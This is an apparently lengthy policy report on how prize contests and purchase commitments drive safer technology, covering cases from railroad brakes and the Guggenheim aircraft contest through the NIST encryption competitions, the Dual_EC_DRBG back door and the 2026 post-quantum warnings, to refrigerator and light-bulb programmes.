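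The committee recorded shocks as well as stopping distances and set a limit on shocks, so a manufacturer could not do well with a brake that stopped the train quickly but wrecked the cargo. In 1893 the trade paper Railroad Gazette described three trials of another company's brake. In the first two the brakes would not release, and in the third the shocks were nearly double the limit. The company was by then selling a version with a materially different valve, so buyers could not rely on any of these results.

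Even without a contest, Westinghouse had a strong reason to fix his brake, since railroads owned more than 800,000 freight cars. Some western railroads had begun fitting air brakes to freight cars before the trials. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had them on 75 to 80 percent of its freight cars, according to research notes from Stanford University. The trials probably sped up the redesign by exposing the fault in front of the main customers, but someone would probably have solved the problem within a few years anyway.

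Railroads acting separately could not easily have agreed on a brake. Usselman argues that most equipped their freight trains only after they had found ways to make such decisions together. Even after agreeing, they did not buy quickly. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required power brakes on trains in interstate commerce, and many railroads asked for more time because of the depression. The brake's later spread therefore owes a good deal to the law, while the contest helped by producing a brake that worked on long trains before Congress acted.

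### The Guggenheim aircraft competition

The Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics announced its Safe Aircraft Competition in April 1927. The fund wanted aircraft that were less likely to stall and spin at low speed but kept "the good practical qualities of present day aircraft", as quoted in Aviation Week (1930). The first prize was $100,000, and five further prizes were worth $10,000 each.

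The rules set targets for both safety and usefulness, so a designer could not win with a very safe aircraft that was too slow to be useful. According to All-Aero's *Curtiss 54 Tanager* (2024), an aircraft had to fly safely at 35 miles an hour, reach at least 110, climb to 35 feet within 500 feet of its starting point, and carry two people for three hours.

According to Visschedijk's *Curtiss 54 Tanager* (2025), the American manufacturer Curtiss soon decided that no existing aircraft could be adapted to these rules. It designed a new biplane, the Tanager, with flaps along the full length of both wings and slots that opened at low speed to delay a stall. Fifteen manufacturers had entered by August 1929, according to The Spectator's *Aviation* (1929). Most of the aircraft that arrived for testing failed. The encyclopedia article *Guggenheim Safe Aircraft Competition* lists three withdrawals,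 two damaged aircraft and eight disqualifications. The Tanager won in January 1930.

Accounts differ on how close the result was. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the Tanager beat an aircraft from the British company Handley Page by one point. Another version of *Guggenheim Safe Aircraft Competition* lists the British aircraft as disqualified for failing a glide test. If that is right, only one aircraft qualified and the points hardly affected the result.

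Handley Page already had a patent on the slots, so the contest did not produce them. Time reported that the company's founder had sued for three times any prize the Tanager might win. Both leading aircraft used slots, so the contest mainly showed how well existing devices could work together in one machine. Slots and flaps later became common on aircraft, but they might well have done so without the contest.

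Curtiss built only one Tanager. A June 1930 newspaper article, *Safe Aviation* (Papers Past), observed that manufacturers cared far more about production and sales than about building "freak machines" for a contest. The result also came about ten weeks after the stock market crash, when few people were likely to buy a private plane, so poor timing may explain the lack of sales as well as the rules do. Still, nobody had promised to buy the winner, whereas the lifeboat contest had a sponsor who ordered boats, and the brake makers at Burlington were demonstrating their brakes to their customers.

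### Longitude and the single successful trial

Even a realistic test may not show whether others can reproduce the result. The Longitude Act of 1714 offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree (30 minutes) of longitude on a voyage to the West Indies, once it had been "found Practicable and Useful at Sea". On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, John Harrison's timekeeper, now called H4, was wrong by only five seconds after allowance for its known rate. This was equivalent to 1¼ minutes of longitude, well within the Act's limit.

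Harrison thought he had won, but the Board of Longitude, which judged the contest, insisted on a second voyage. Parliament then passed a new Act in 1765 that let Harrison collect half the reward for explaining how his timekeeper, H4, worked. To get the rest, he had to show that it could be replicated, according to the encyclopedia article *Longitude prize*. The Harrisons complained that the commissioners had unfairly changed the rules, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*. H4 then performed badly in ten months of tests at Greenwich, and Harrison disputed the results.

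*Law and Longitude*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Board interpreted the statute reasonably, contrary to the popular view that it cheated Harrison. The Board seems to have been right about the substance, because a navy could not rely on one watch that only its inventor could make. But an entrant could hardly have guessed from the words "practicable and useful" how many voyages and copies the Board would require. The sponsor could have avoided much of the dispute by stating those numbers in 1714.

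### Narrow and open specifications

These sponsors all knew which problem they wanted solved. A sponsor that is less sure can let entrants choose the problem as well as the design. Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2025), using a US Air Force programme that funds research by small firms. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

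Howell and colleagues gave the most weight to firms just above and just below the cutoff for an award, because better firms win more often and comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget set the cutoff, so firms just on either side of it should have been much alike. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

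Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, venture capital investment by 12 points and a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, even though it paid about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an open one. Conventional winners seemed more likely to win further awards from the same programme, but the Air Force regards this as a failure because it wants firms to move on to supplying useful products.

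Open competitions attracted younger firms, many of them from places such as Silicon Valley, but this probably does not fully explain their success. Among 507 firms that had previously applied to a conventional competition, an open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Winners of conventional competitions also produced more and better patents when the topic was less specific. Under pessimistic assumptions, unobserved differences between firms could still account for about half of the gap in defence contracts and venture capital. The estimates are also imprecise, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

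The lesson for safety contests is limited, because contracts, patents and investment do not show that a product is safe, and the evaluators judged proposals rather than testing finished machines. If every entrant chooses a different problem, the sponsor has no common test for ranking them. But a performance specification that leaves the design open can still be too narrow if the sponsor has chosen the wrong problem, as the silver paint example shows. A sponsor could sensibly ask openly for hazards and possible remedies first, and then hold a contest on those that judges can test. Howell and colleagues similarly suggest that governments ask firms for information before writing their requirements.

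### Choosing the rules of a contest

A sponsor can pay for reaching a threshold or for being the best entry by a deadline. A threshold protects the sponsor from paying for poor work, but to set one the sponsor has to know roughly what is possible. If the threshold is too low, the sponsor pays for something it could have had anyway, and if it is too high, capable teams stay away. Paying for the best entry avoids having to set a threshold, but the sponsor may end up paying for poor work if all the entries are weak.

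For safety, it usually makes sense to set pass marks for the qualities that entrants must not trade away, then rank the entrants that pass. The lifeboat committee should have required self-righting instead of giving it six points. When points are simply added together, a boat that stays capsized and drowns its crew can make up the lost points by being fast. But each extra pass mark excludes more entrants, as the Guggenheim judges found, so the sponsor should reserve pass marks for failures that nothing else can offset.

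Judges should have no stake in the result and should have experience of the conditions in which people will use the product. The lifeboat judges lacked that experience, and one of them, Peake, later designed the boat that the institution adopted. He gave his design away, so this did little harm, but a commercial designer in his position would have had a reason to mark down good rivals. If several evaluators score separately, as in the Air Force programme, no single judge can easily decide who wins. For security software, a sponsor can also publish the designs and invite outsiders to attack them.

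Realistic tests are expensive. Ward pointed out that a good lifeboat rarely cost less than £200, that crews would demand high pay to test it in a rough sea, and that somebody would have to support their families if it sank. Few inventors could afford this, so a sponsor that wants such trials has to pay for them. It can save money by using models or simulations to choose a few finalists, as long as it does not treat the first stage as proof of safety. Testing is harder still in AI contests because researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure an AI system's safety.

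The sponsor should also repeat the trials, preferably on ordinary copies that the inventor did not prepare. Beeching's later lifeboats lacked the sealed chambers of his model, and the brake company changed its valve after testing. The sponsor could pay part of the prize after the first success and the rest once other manufacturers' copies have passed, and could require a new test after any important change. Delaying part of the payment is hard on small teams, so the first payment should at least cover the cost of making the copies.

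## Competitions whose winner becomes the standard: NIST cryptography

Since 1997, NIST has chosen encryption standards by publishing all the competition entries and letting anyone try to break them, for years if necessary. Encryption is much cheaper to test than a lifeboat because people can attack it from a desk.

### What an encryption standard does

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read. An attacker can either steal the key or solve a difficult mathematical problem (Deutscher, 2026, *NSA urges faster post-quantum cryptography rollouts amid AI advances*). Only the key is secret. A public standard specifies every detail of the method, so that one company's browser can exchange messages with another company's server.

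A cipher scrambles data with a key that both sides share. Public-key methods let two strangers agree on such a key over a public channel, and let people sign messages or software so that others can check where they came from. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, and with a good one it is practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint.

Customers can't judge for themselves how secure a cipher is. A weak cipher produces the same sort of gibberish as a strong one and decrypts it just as reliably. Even experts can't prove that a practical cipher is secure. They can only try to break it and report how far they got.

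### From draft criteria to a purchasing rule

A NIST contest typically goes through eight steps:

1. NIST publishes draft criteria and asks for comments.
2. It issues an open call. Entrants from any country may submit a full specification, working code, their own analysis of possible attacks and a statement about patents.
3. It publishes every submission that meets the formal requirements.
4. Anyone may attack the entries and publish the results. After each round, NIST drops some candidates and usually lets the remaining designers make small changes.
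5. NIST publishes a report with its reasons for keeping or dropping each candidate.
6. It drafts a standard based on the winner, takes comments again, and issues a Federal Information Processing Standard.
7. Accredited private laboratories test products that use the standard, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart certifies those that pass.
8. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use certified products. A 2002 law, the Federal Information Security Management Act, took away their power to waive NIST's standards.

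The laboratories in the seventh step check only whether a product follows the standard, so finding flaws in the standard itself depends on the attacks in the fourth step. Certification can also be slow. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), a June 2026 executive order required NIST to simplify and speed it up.

NIST has run three large contests to choose cryptographic standards. One was for a cipher, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and another was for a hash function, which became SHA-3. The third was for public-key methods that could withstand attacks by a quantum computer.

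| | AES | SHA-3 | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal call | September 1997 | November 2007 | December 2016 |
| Submissions received | 21 | 64 | 82 |
| Accepted for the first round | 15 | 51 | 69 |
| Left in later rounds | 5 | 14, then 5 | 26, then 15 |
| Choice announced | October 2000 | October 2012 | July 2022 (four), March 2025 (one more) |
| Standard issued | November 2001 | August 2015 | August 2024 (the first three) |

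### The AES contest

The contest was meant to find a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NIST's predecessor adopted in 1977. IBM had designed DES in consultation with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, and kept the reasons for the design secret. Many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness. The more obvious problem was that the key was only 56 bits long, which allowed about 72 quadrillion possible values. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost it less than $250,000.

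NIST asked for a royalty-free cipher with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. A machine that could try every DES key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. The remaining danger was a mathematical weakness that would let an attacker avoid trying every key.

The 15 accepted candidates came from 12 countries. Cryptographers soon found weaknesses in some of them, including one in Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA at the same conference where its designers presented it. In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, Rijndael from the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, Serpent from Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen, and Twofish from a team led by Bruce Schneier.

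Nobody broke a finalist, but attacks on weakened versions helped NIST compare them. These ciphers repeat a scrambling step many times, and cryptographers usually start by attacking versions with fewer repetitions, or rounds. By 2000 the best published attacks on Rijndael with a 128-bit key worked on 7 of its 10 rounds, while the best attacks on Serpent worked on 9 of 32. Serpent therefore had a larger safety margin, but it was slower in software. In its report on the contest, NIST concluded that all five finalists were secure enough, so in effect it chose among them on speed and flexibility. It picked Rijndael because the cipher ran well on everything from smart cards to large computers.

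Many of the experts agreed, including people whose own designs had lost. On feedback forms at the last conference, 86 participants favoured Rijndael and 10 opposed it, while 13 favoured IBM's MARS and 84 opposed it.

Only federal agencies were required to use AES, but it became a de facto standard elsewhere too. The NSA approved it for classified information in 2003, the WPA2 security standard for Wi-Fi adopted it in 2004, and Intel began adding AES instructions to its processors in 2010. In 2011 three researchers published an attack on the full cipher, but it was only about four times faster than trying every key, which makes no practical difference.

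In *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, a study for NIST, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) estimated the standard's benefits at $250 billion or more over about 20 years. They asked makers and users of encryption what costs the standard had helped them avoid, then scaled up the answers. Benefits were 29 times costs for the organisations that replied, and 1,976 times costs for the whole economy. The second ratio is nearly 70 times the first, so the $250 billion estimate depends mainly on whether the respondents were typical. A further weakness, shared with the Baldrige award study that Scott also worked on, is that respondents had to imagine what would have happened without the programme being studied.

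That world would still have had encryption. Companies could have gone on using triple DES, which applies the old cipher three times and is slow, or settled on one of several newer ciphers that were already free. The contest's main effect was to bring agreement on a single, well-tested cipher some years sooner. This is surely worth a lot to an industry whose products have to work together, but the survey doesn't show how many years sooner the agreement came.

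### SHA-3, a sound standard with few customers

In 2004 and 2005 the Chinese mathematician Wang Xiaoyun and colleagues published attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, two widely used hash functions. NIST feared that SHA-2, a newer relative of SHA-1, would also prove vulnerable, and opened a contest for a replacement. Keccak won in 2012. Joan Daemen, one of its four designers, had also co-designed Rijndael.

But SHA-2 remained secure, was often faster in software and was already in use in products, so most companies had no reason to replace it. SHA-3 became a backup, which is useful but attracts few buyers. Its largest use may turn out to be indirect, since the new post-quantum standards use Keccak internally.

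### The post-quantum contest

Most public-key encryption depends on the difficulty of either factoring large numbers, as in RSA, or solving a related problem on elliptic curves. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both. No such computer existed when NIST opened its third contest in 2016, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic and read it once one is available. NIST said from the start that it expected to choose several winners, so that one discovery would not defeat them all.

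Two candidates failed very late in the competition. One was Rainbow, a signature method whose basic design dated from 2005 and one of seven finalists in the third round. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research, published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His attack recovered the secret key of Rainbow's smallest version in 53 hours on average.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, lasted a few months longer. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 about the geometry of curves, which few cryptographers knew. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately weakened version of SIKE, which the attack did in about six minutes.

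By then NIST had chosen four other methods, and in August 2024 it made three of them standards, which are mandatory for federal systems, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. As of late November 2026, the standard for the fourth, a signature scheme named FN-DSA, was still pending. In 2025 NIST also picked HQC, which relies on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

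According to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage. ML-DSA has spread more slowly because signatures seemed less urgent. An attacker can store today's messages and decrypt them in ten years, but can't use a signature forged then to break into a system today.

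### What survival under attack is worth

The contest encouraged the research that broke Rainbow and SIKE before NIST had made either one a standard, so the breaks don't show that the contest failed. They do suggest that a few years of public attack may not find every flaw. Both candidates had been in the contest for more than four years when they were broken, and SIKE's underlying idea had been public for eleven.

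Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design several entries and has often criticised NIST, estimated how often submissions fail in *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023). He counted a submission as broken if its smallest version was easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key. By that measure, researchers had broken 48 percent of the 69 first-round submissions. They broke 21 during the first round, which lasted a little over a year, and 12 of the remaining 48, or one in four, over the next few years.

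Candidates that NIST advanced to the second round did no better, and researchers later broke 36 percent of them. NIST may have chosen badly, but cryptographers also spend more time attacking candidates that are still in the running, so they are more likely to find flaws in those and may miss flaws in entries that get less attention.

How long a candidate has survived therefore means little unless we know who attacked it, how hard they tried and with what tools. NIST's choices benefited from research that began long before the contest. The idea behind SLH-DSA goes back to the 1970s, and researchers had worked on lattices, the grids of points behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, since the 1990s. Users can also protect themselves by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tested SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, three years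 before it was broken.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard without a contest

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers need a good source of random numbers. In 2006 NIST recommended four methods for generating them. The NSA had written one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST took public comments on a draft but did not hold a competition.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step, it takes a secret number s, publishes most of the point s·Q as its random output, and uses s·P to produce the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number e such that P = e·Q can recover s·Q by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, then multiply it by e. This gives e·s·Q = s·P, and with it every later output. Working out e from P and Q is very hard, but whoever chooses Q can easily choose it so that they know e.

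The standard did not explain how the NSA had picked the points. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a public conference. NIST kept the method anyway, and advised against using it only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST withdrew the method the following year.

Dual_EC_DRBG would have had little chance of winning a contest. It was far slower than the other three methods, researchers had found a slight bias in its output by 2006, and rivals would have demanded to know how its elliptic-curve points were chosen. Even without a contest, outside researchers found the main problem within about a year. The larger failure was that NIST did nothing about it for six years.

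Government purchasing made matters worse. Companies that wanted federal customers needed certification, and a product that used the method could be certified only if it used the NSA's points. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's own value of Q, probably to read the traffic of Juniper's customers.

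### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems include military command networks and the communications of intelligence agencies. The NSA's new reason was that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption in use. It did not name the companies or the algorithms, as Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*.

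The advisory lists algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the list, which includes EdDSA signatures and all elliptic curves except the larger P-384 and P-521. The list therefore includes P-256, one of the most common curves on the web. As stopgaps, the NSA accepts P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys, and even 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

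The security engineer Ryan Hurst was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) would have expected the advisory to include P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA even without a new attack, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified them. But the earlier guidance doesn't explain everything. As Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?*, it also excludes 2,048-bit RSA, which the new list leaves out. Experts had considered P-256 stronger than 2,048-bit RSA. Garrett allows for an innocent explanation, that some old equipment can handle only 2,048-bit RSA.

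Two later pieces of evidence favour Valsorda's reading. The day after the advisory, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificates, which confirm a site's identity, if they were issued under a P-256 key (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Google, 2026). Hurst (2026) calculates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired certificates depends on such a key. Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256, according to *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026).

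On the same day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Chrome will keep accepting P-256 in a website's own key, so an attack is probably still expensive. The weakness is therefore probably real, but the public cannot tell how serious it is.

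Several deadlines were already approaching, the most urgent from the NSA's list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). This purchasing rule requires the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use.

| Date | What falls due | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms (CNSA 2.0) | National security systems and their suppliers |
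| 15 March 2027 | Chrome rejects certificates issued under a P-256 key | Public websites |
| 2030 | Agencies complete the move to post-quantum methods; the earlier deadline was 2035 | Federal agencies |
| 31 December 2030 | Contractors comply with NIST's post-quantum standards, under rules still to be proposed | Federal contractors |

The first and third dates come from *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The two 2030 deadlines come from the June 2026 executive order. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office told agencies how to carry out that order.

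The January deadline matters most for equipment that is hard to update. In some devices, the algorithm that checks the software is built into the hardware, and the NSA warns in a press release, reprinted by Design & Reuse as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, that a bad purchase may later mean replacing the device. Hurst thinks the advisory will help government buyers insist on replaceable algorithms, because they can now cite it when a colleague asks why the contract requires them.

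The NSA generated the P-256 curve, and NIST adopted it in 2000 without a contest. The lack of a contest may not explain the whole problem, because Valsorda suspects that it also affects Curve25519, whose designer, Bernstein, explained every choice in public. If Valsorda is right, AI systems found something that cryptographers had missed in about twenty years of studying both curves.

### AI systems as attackers

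Researchers have now used AI to look for attacks on the contest winners as well. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several papers on lattices, produced with unreleased versions of its AI model, Claude. It had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the type of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The British agency says this work is separate from the discovery behind the NSA's warning.

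The attack's advantage grows with the size of a lattice's individual blocks. The standards keep every block at size 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks, which makes the attack much slower. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical. The group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, expects the new attack to improve but does not know whether it will ever threaten real systems.

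Valsorda finds the result mildly reassuring because it suggests that AI companies have been trying to break the new standards and that this was the best they could do. The inference is reasonable but weak as long as companies announce only their successes. The review group asks them to publish what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort each attempt took. With that information, surviving an AI attack could count as evidence in future contests, much as the attacks on shortened ciphers did in the AES contest.

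The group also wants NIST to standardise more methods that rely on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. After the past few weeks, it is hard to disagree. If AI can overturn a twenty-year-old assumption without warning, a backup may be needed quickly, even though having one seemed a luxury when SHA-2 remained unbroken.

### Why public attack worked

Everyone in these contests could agree on what counted as a break. In the post-quantum contest, NIST required an encryption method to keep a message secret even from an attacker who could have up to 2^64 other messages decrypted. The method's smallest version also had to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. When Beullens published a program that recovered Rainbow's keys, no panel had to decide whether he was right. AI red-teaming contests have no comparably exact definition of a failure.

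Rivals also had good reasons to look for flaws. NIST offered no prize money, but a cryptographer who breaks a well-known design gains a publication and a reputation, and may eliminate a competitor. Jintai Ding, one of Rainbow's designers, led an attack on LUOV, a rival signature method that Beullens had helped to design. Beullens later broke Rainbow. Universities and companies paid both researchers' salaries. A field with few trained attackers could not count on so much testing without paying for it.

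The contests depended on people trusting NIST to act on what the attackers found, and Dual_EC_DRBG damaged that trust. In 2013 NIST proposed making SHA-3 faster by lowering some of its security levels. Keccak's designers had considered the change sound, but other cryptographers objected so strongly that NIST dropped the plan. In 2014 outside reviewers told NIST to hire more cryptographers and rely less on the NSA. Some distrust remains, and in 2022 Bernstein sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA during the post-quantum contest. Because NIST publishes its reasons, critics at least have something specific to dispute.

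Finally, the government bound itself to buy the result. A company that added AES to its products could count on federal customers, and private buyers could rely on the same certificates. Such a commitment helps only if the standard is sound, as Dual_EC_DRBG showed, and agencies don't always obey orders to adopt a standard. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which uses signatures to protect internet address lookups. Federal agencies were supposed to adopt it by December 2009, but NIST can still find federal domains without it. The purchasing rule is more effective when suppliers can't make the sale without complying, though some earlier rules for secure computers failed even then.

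## Guaranteed purchases for products that do not yet exist

The winners of NIST's contests could count on federal customers once their designs became standards. Buyers can also promise a market before anyone has developed the product, and pay only for the units a manufacturer delivers. This requires more of the winner than a cash prize does. Curtiss won the Guggenheim competition by building one Tanager, and did not have to build a second. Under a golden carrot or an advance market commitment, a company earns nothing for a working prototype. It must manufacture the product, and it usually has to find customers too.

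### When a promised market justifies the investment

Suppose a company must spend K to develop a product and prepare to make it. If it succeeds, it will sell Q units at price p, and each unit will cost c to make. If its chance of success is π, the investment is worth making when

π·Q·(p − c) ≥ K.

Say that K is $10 million, the buyers guarantee 250,000 units and the company earns $60 on each. Success would bring in $15 million. With an 80 percent chance of success, the expected return is $12 million, so the company should go ahead.

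If a rival is working on the same product and only one company can get the contract, the chance might fall to 40 percent and the expected return to $6 million. The buyers would then have to pay $40 more per unit, or $10 million more in total, to keep the company interested. Delay has a similar effect. To a company that pays 10 percent a year for its capital, $12 million in four years is worth only $8.2 million now, which is less than K.

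The promise also has to be binding. Once the company has spent K, selling at any price above c is better than not selling at all, so a buyer not bound by a contract could wait and then offer barely more than c. A company that expects this will not spend K in the first place. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who helped develop the idea of advance market commitments, regard them mainly as a solution to this problem.

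Few programmes guarantee that all Q units will be bought. More often the sponsor promises an extra payment for each unit sold, and the company bears the risk that customers will not want the product.

### The Super Efficient Refrigerator Program

In 1991 American refrigerator makers were about to redesign their products. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, prohibited the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, after 1 January 1996. The known substitutes seemed to make refrigerators less efficient. Electric utilities and environmental groups feared that manufacturers would concentrate on replacing CFCs and neglect efficiency. The utilities already gave customers rebates on efficient models, but they applied to products already on the market and did little to encourage manufacturers to develop new ones.

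Twenty-four utilities therefore formed a non-profit company and committed $30 million to it. They saw saving electricity as an alternative to building power stations. Feist, Farhang and colleagues helped design the rules and describe them in *Super Efficient Refrigerators*. A refrigerator had to use at least 25 percent less electricity than the 1993 federal standard allowed, and contain no CFCs. Each bidder proposed a number of units, a delivery schedule and a payment per refrigerator. A bidder that asked for no more than 37.5 cents per kilowatt-hour saved in the first year could draw on more than $27 million. One that asked for more, up to 50 cents, could draw only on a smaller sum.

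The utilities paid the manufacturer rather than the customer. A study they had commissioned estimated that a customer rebate would have to be about 82 percent larger than a payment to the manufacturer to bring the refrigerator down to the price of an ordinary one. In return for the payment, the winner could not charge shops more for the refrigerator than for a comparable model.

Fourteen manufacturers sent in proposals in 1992. Whirlpool and Frigidaire reached the final round and built prototypes. On 29 June 1993 the programme chose Whirlpool, which committed to make and distribute 250,000 refrigerators. Whirlpool's first model used 29.7 percent less electricity than the standard allowed. Dividing the available money by the promised number of units gives a payment of about $110 per refrigerator.

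Whirlpool started production in February 1994. It was already developing many of the technologies, but the contest got them into production much sooner. According to Suozzo and Nadel, in *Learning the Lessons of Market Transformation Programs*, the company brought the product out in about half the usual time.

Selling the refrigerators was harder, and by December 1995 sales were behind the schedule in Whirlpool's proposal. Whirlpool blamed the paperwork dealers had to complete to prove to the utilities that each refrigerator had gone to a household in their area. Others blamed Whirlpool for doing too little to promote the product and train dealers. The refrigerator was also a large side-by-side model, a type that made up only about 30 percent of the market.

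Price also mattered. In *Market Transformation*, an evaluation of the programme for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Lee and Conger interviewed 101 dealers who sold the refrigerator. They calculated from the dealers' estimates that it would make up about 30 percent of sales in its category if it cost no more than a comparable model, and that each extra $100 would reduce this share by about 10 percentage points. Dealers who saw price as a problem said the refrigerator cost $150 to $400 more than comparable models. The limit on the wholesale price did not apply to retail prices, and some shops apparently charged extra for the refrigerator even though the utilities had already subsidised it.

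Whirlpool also sold a nearly identical model, the Energy-Wise, for $1,500 in the rest of the country, without the subsidy. BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refrigerators* (1996) reports that the company withdrew it in 1996, about a year after its introduction, because too few people bought it. This is the clearest evidence that the programme had not created a lasting market for the product.

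### What rivals and regulators did next

The utilities hoped that other manufacturers would bring out similar refrigerators to compete with Whirlpool's. In mid-1993, no major manufacturer made one that beat the federal standard by 25 percent. Lee and Conger counted more than 75 such models on the market by January 1996, all without CFCs. Amana and General Electric introduced some of them and advertised their efficiency. Frigidaire never sold its losing design, but it used some of the technology in other products.

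It is hard to say how many of these models the programme was responsible for. Every manufacturer had to replace CFCs anyway and expected a stricter efficiency standard later in the decade. The average efficiency of large side-by-side refrigerators improved by about 5 percent a year both before the 1993 standard had any influence and after the programme began. Most dealers credited regulation for the improvements. Most manufacturers said that the programme had little lasting effect on their products, though they had a reason to play it down while negotiating over the next standard. A Whirlpool spokesman said that the company could easily remove the efficient components once the payments ended.

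Lee and Conger conclude that the programme affected several manufacturers but had a modest average effect on the industry. They estimate that its benefits exceeded its costs even without counting any effect on rivals. That estimate was preliminary and could change substantially depending on how much extra dealers charged.

The programme may have had more influence on the mandatory standard. Manufacturers, utilities and environmental groups negotiated for about two years and announced an agreement in November 1994. Pacific Gas and Electric, Southern California Edison, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy took part in the talks and had also helped to create the refrigerator programme. The negotiators did not discuss the technical details of Whirlpool's refrigerator, but some cited it as evidence that a manufacturer could make an efficient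 model without CFCs at a reasonable cost. Suozzo and Nadel add that the environmental side, knowing what Whirlpool had achieved, was reluctant to accept much less.

This evidence mattered because US law requires the Department of Energy to set the standard at the largest improvement that is both technologically feasible and economically justified. In 1989 the department had decided that vacuum insulation panels were feasible but not justified, because the chemical industry probably could not supply enough of the raw materials in time, as the department recalled in the Federal Register (1995). Whirlpool put vacuum panels in its programme refrigerators in 1995. A product on sale is better evidence on such a question than an engineer's forecast, though it doesn't settle it.

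The new standard was close to the agreement. The department published it in April 1997 and it took effect in July 2001, eight years after Whirlpool won, according to *Department of Energy*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. GAO reported that the department expected it to make full-size refrigerators 22 to 30 percent more efficient and about $80 more expensive. Some standard would have come anyway, since the law required a review by November 1994. The programme probably helped make the standard stricter, but nobody has measured by how much.

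### The L Prize for light bulbs

In 2007 Congress told the Department of Energy to hold a contest for efficient replacements for common light bulbs. The department's L Prize offered $10 million for a replacement for the 60-watt incandescent bulb, $5 million for one for a type of halogen spotlight, and $5 million for a more advanced "21st Century Lamp". It was a cash prize with some features of a purchase commitment. The winner had to be ready to make at least 250,000 bulbs in the first year. Thirty-one utilities and efficiency organisations agreed to support the winner with promotions and incentives, and the government was to write purchasing guidelines for its own agencies.

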